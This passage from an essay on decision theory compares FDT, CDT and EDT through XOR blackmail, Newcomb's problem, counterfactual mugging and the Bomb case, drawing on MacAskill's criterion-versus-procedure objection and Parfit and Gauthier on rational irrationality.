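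The post uses a variant of XOR blackmail against EDT. A house has a 50% chance of termites, which would cost $100,000. A predictor sends the owner a message if the house has termites, if the owner would respond by paying $1,000, or both. Suppose the predictor never errs. An EDT agent that receives the message expects to lose $100,000 if it refuses and $51,000 if it pays, so it pays. Averaged over all houses, owners who would pay lose $51,000 and those who would refuse lose $50,000.

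A resolute CDT agent could avoid the bad result by entering Room 2 with a plan to take the envelope and sticking to it. The post answers that anyone who allows this should also let agents resolve to leave the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent, and so can't use Causal/Evidential Dominance against FDT. That seems right, but it leaves open whether a resolution can make the later act rational. Spencer and Wells instead use their case to reject the dominance argument for two-boxing, because they think a rational agent takes the envelope, but they still defend two-boxing on other grounds.

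### Acts, policies and kinds of agent

MacAskill suspects that FDT and CDT answer different questions. A *criterion of rightness* specifies which acts are right, while a *decision procedure* is something an agent can follow. Similarly, the rules of chess specify what counts as winning, but a player who wants to win needs other advice, such as not to bring the queen out early. CDT and EDT assess acts directly, as a criterion of rightness does, but Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be recommending a decision procedure when they claim that FDT agents achieve more utility.

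If decision procedures are judged by how well their followers do, MacAskill thinks the best one will depend on the world. In a society that burned followers of FDT at the stake, a parent would hope their child followed something else. Real people also do better with rough rules than with any of these theories, because the calculations are too long. Yudkowsky and Soares would call the burning example unfair. The problem of long calculations comes from human limits and applies to CDT as well.

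MacAskill instead proposes assessing everything, including acts, characters, rules and procedures, by its causal effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act while a cooperative character is the right one to have, because other people notice and respond to it. The table separates these questions for problems in which the prediction depends on what the agent's computation would return.

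| Question | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging, after losing | Bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which act has the best effects now? | Both boxes | Refuse | Right |
| Which policy was best before any observation? | One box | Pay | Left |
| What should a causal designer build before the forecast and any toss? | A one-boxer | An agent that pays | An agent that takes Left |
| What should a causal designer build after the forecast, knowing what the agent knows? | A two-boxer | An agent that refuses | An agent that takes Right |

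Some of the disagreement disappears once people specify which question they mean. Causal decision theorists can accept the third row, and UDT agents can accept that the first row correctly describes physical effects. Demski doesn't think this makes the theories compatible. FDT assesses the output of a computation on a given input, and its supporters think the best policy should also determine the act. They also appeal to reflective consistency, which CDT lacks.

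In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) returned to a long argument with Gauthier about whether a disposition worth having makes the acts it leads to rational. Parfit still thought it doesn't. Gauthier conceded that an agent can know a moral act will be worse for them, but still held that acting rationally requires acting morally.

An agent facing the boxes can't tell from the table which row to act on. The agent has to make the choice itself, unlike a designer, who can build a one-boxer and leave the choice to the machine.
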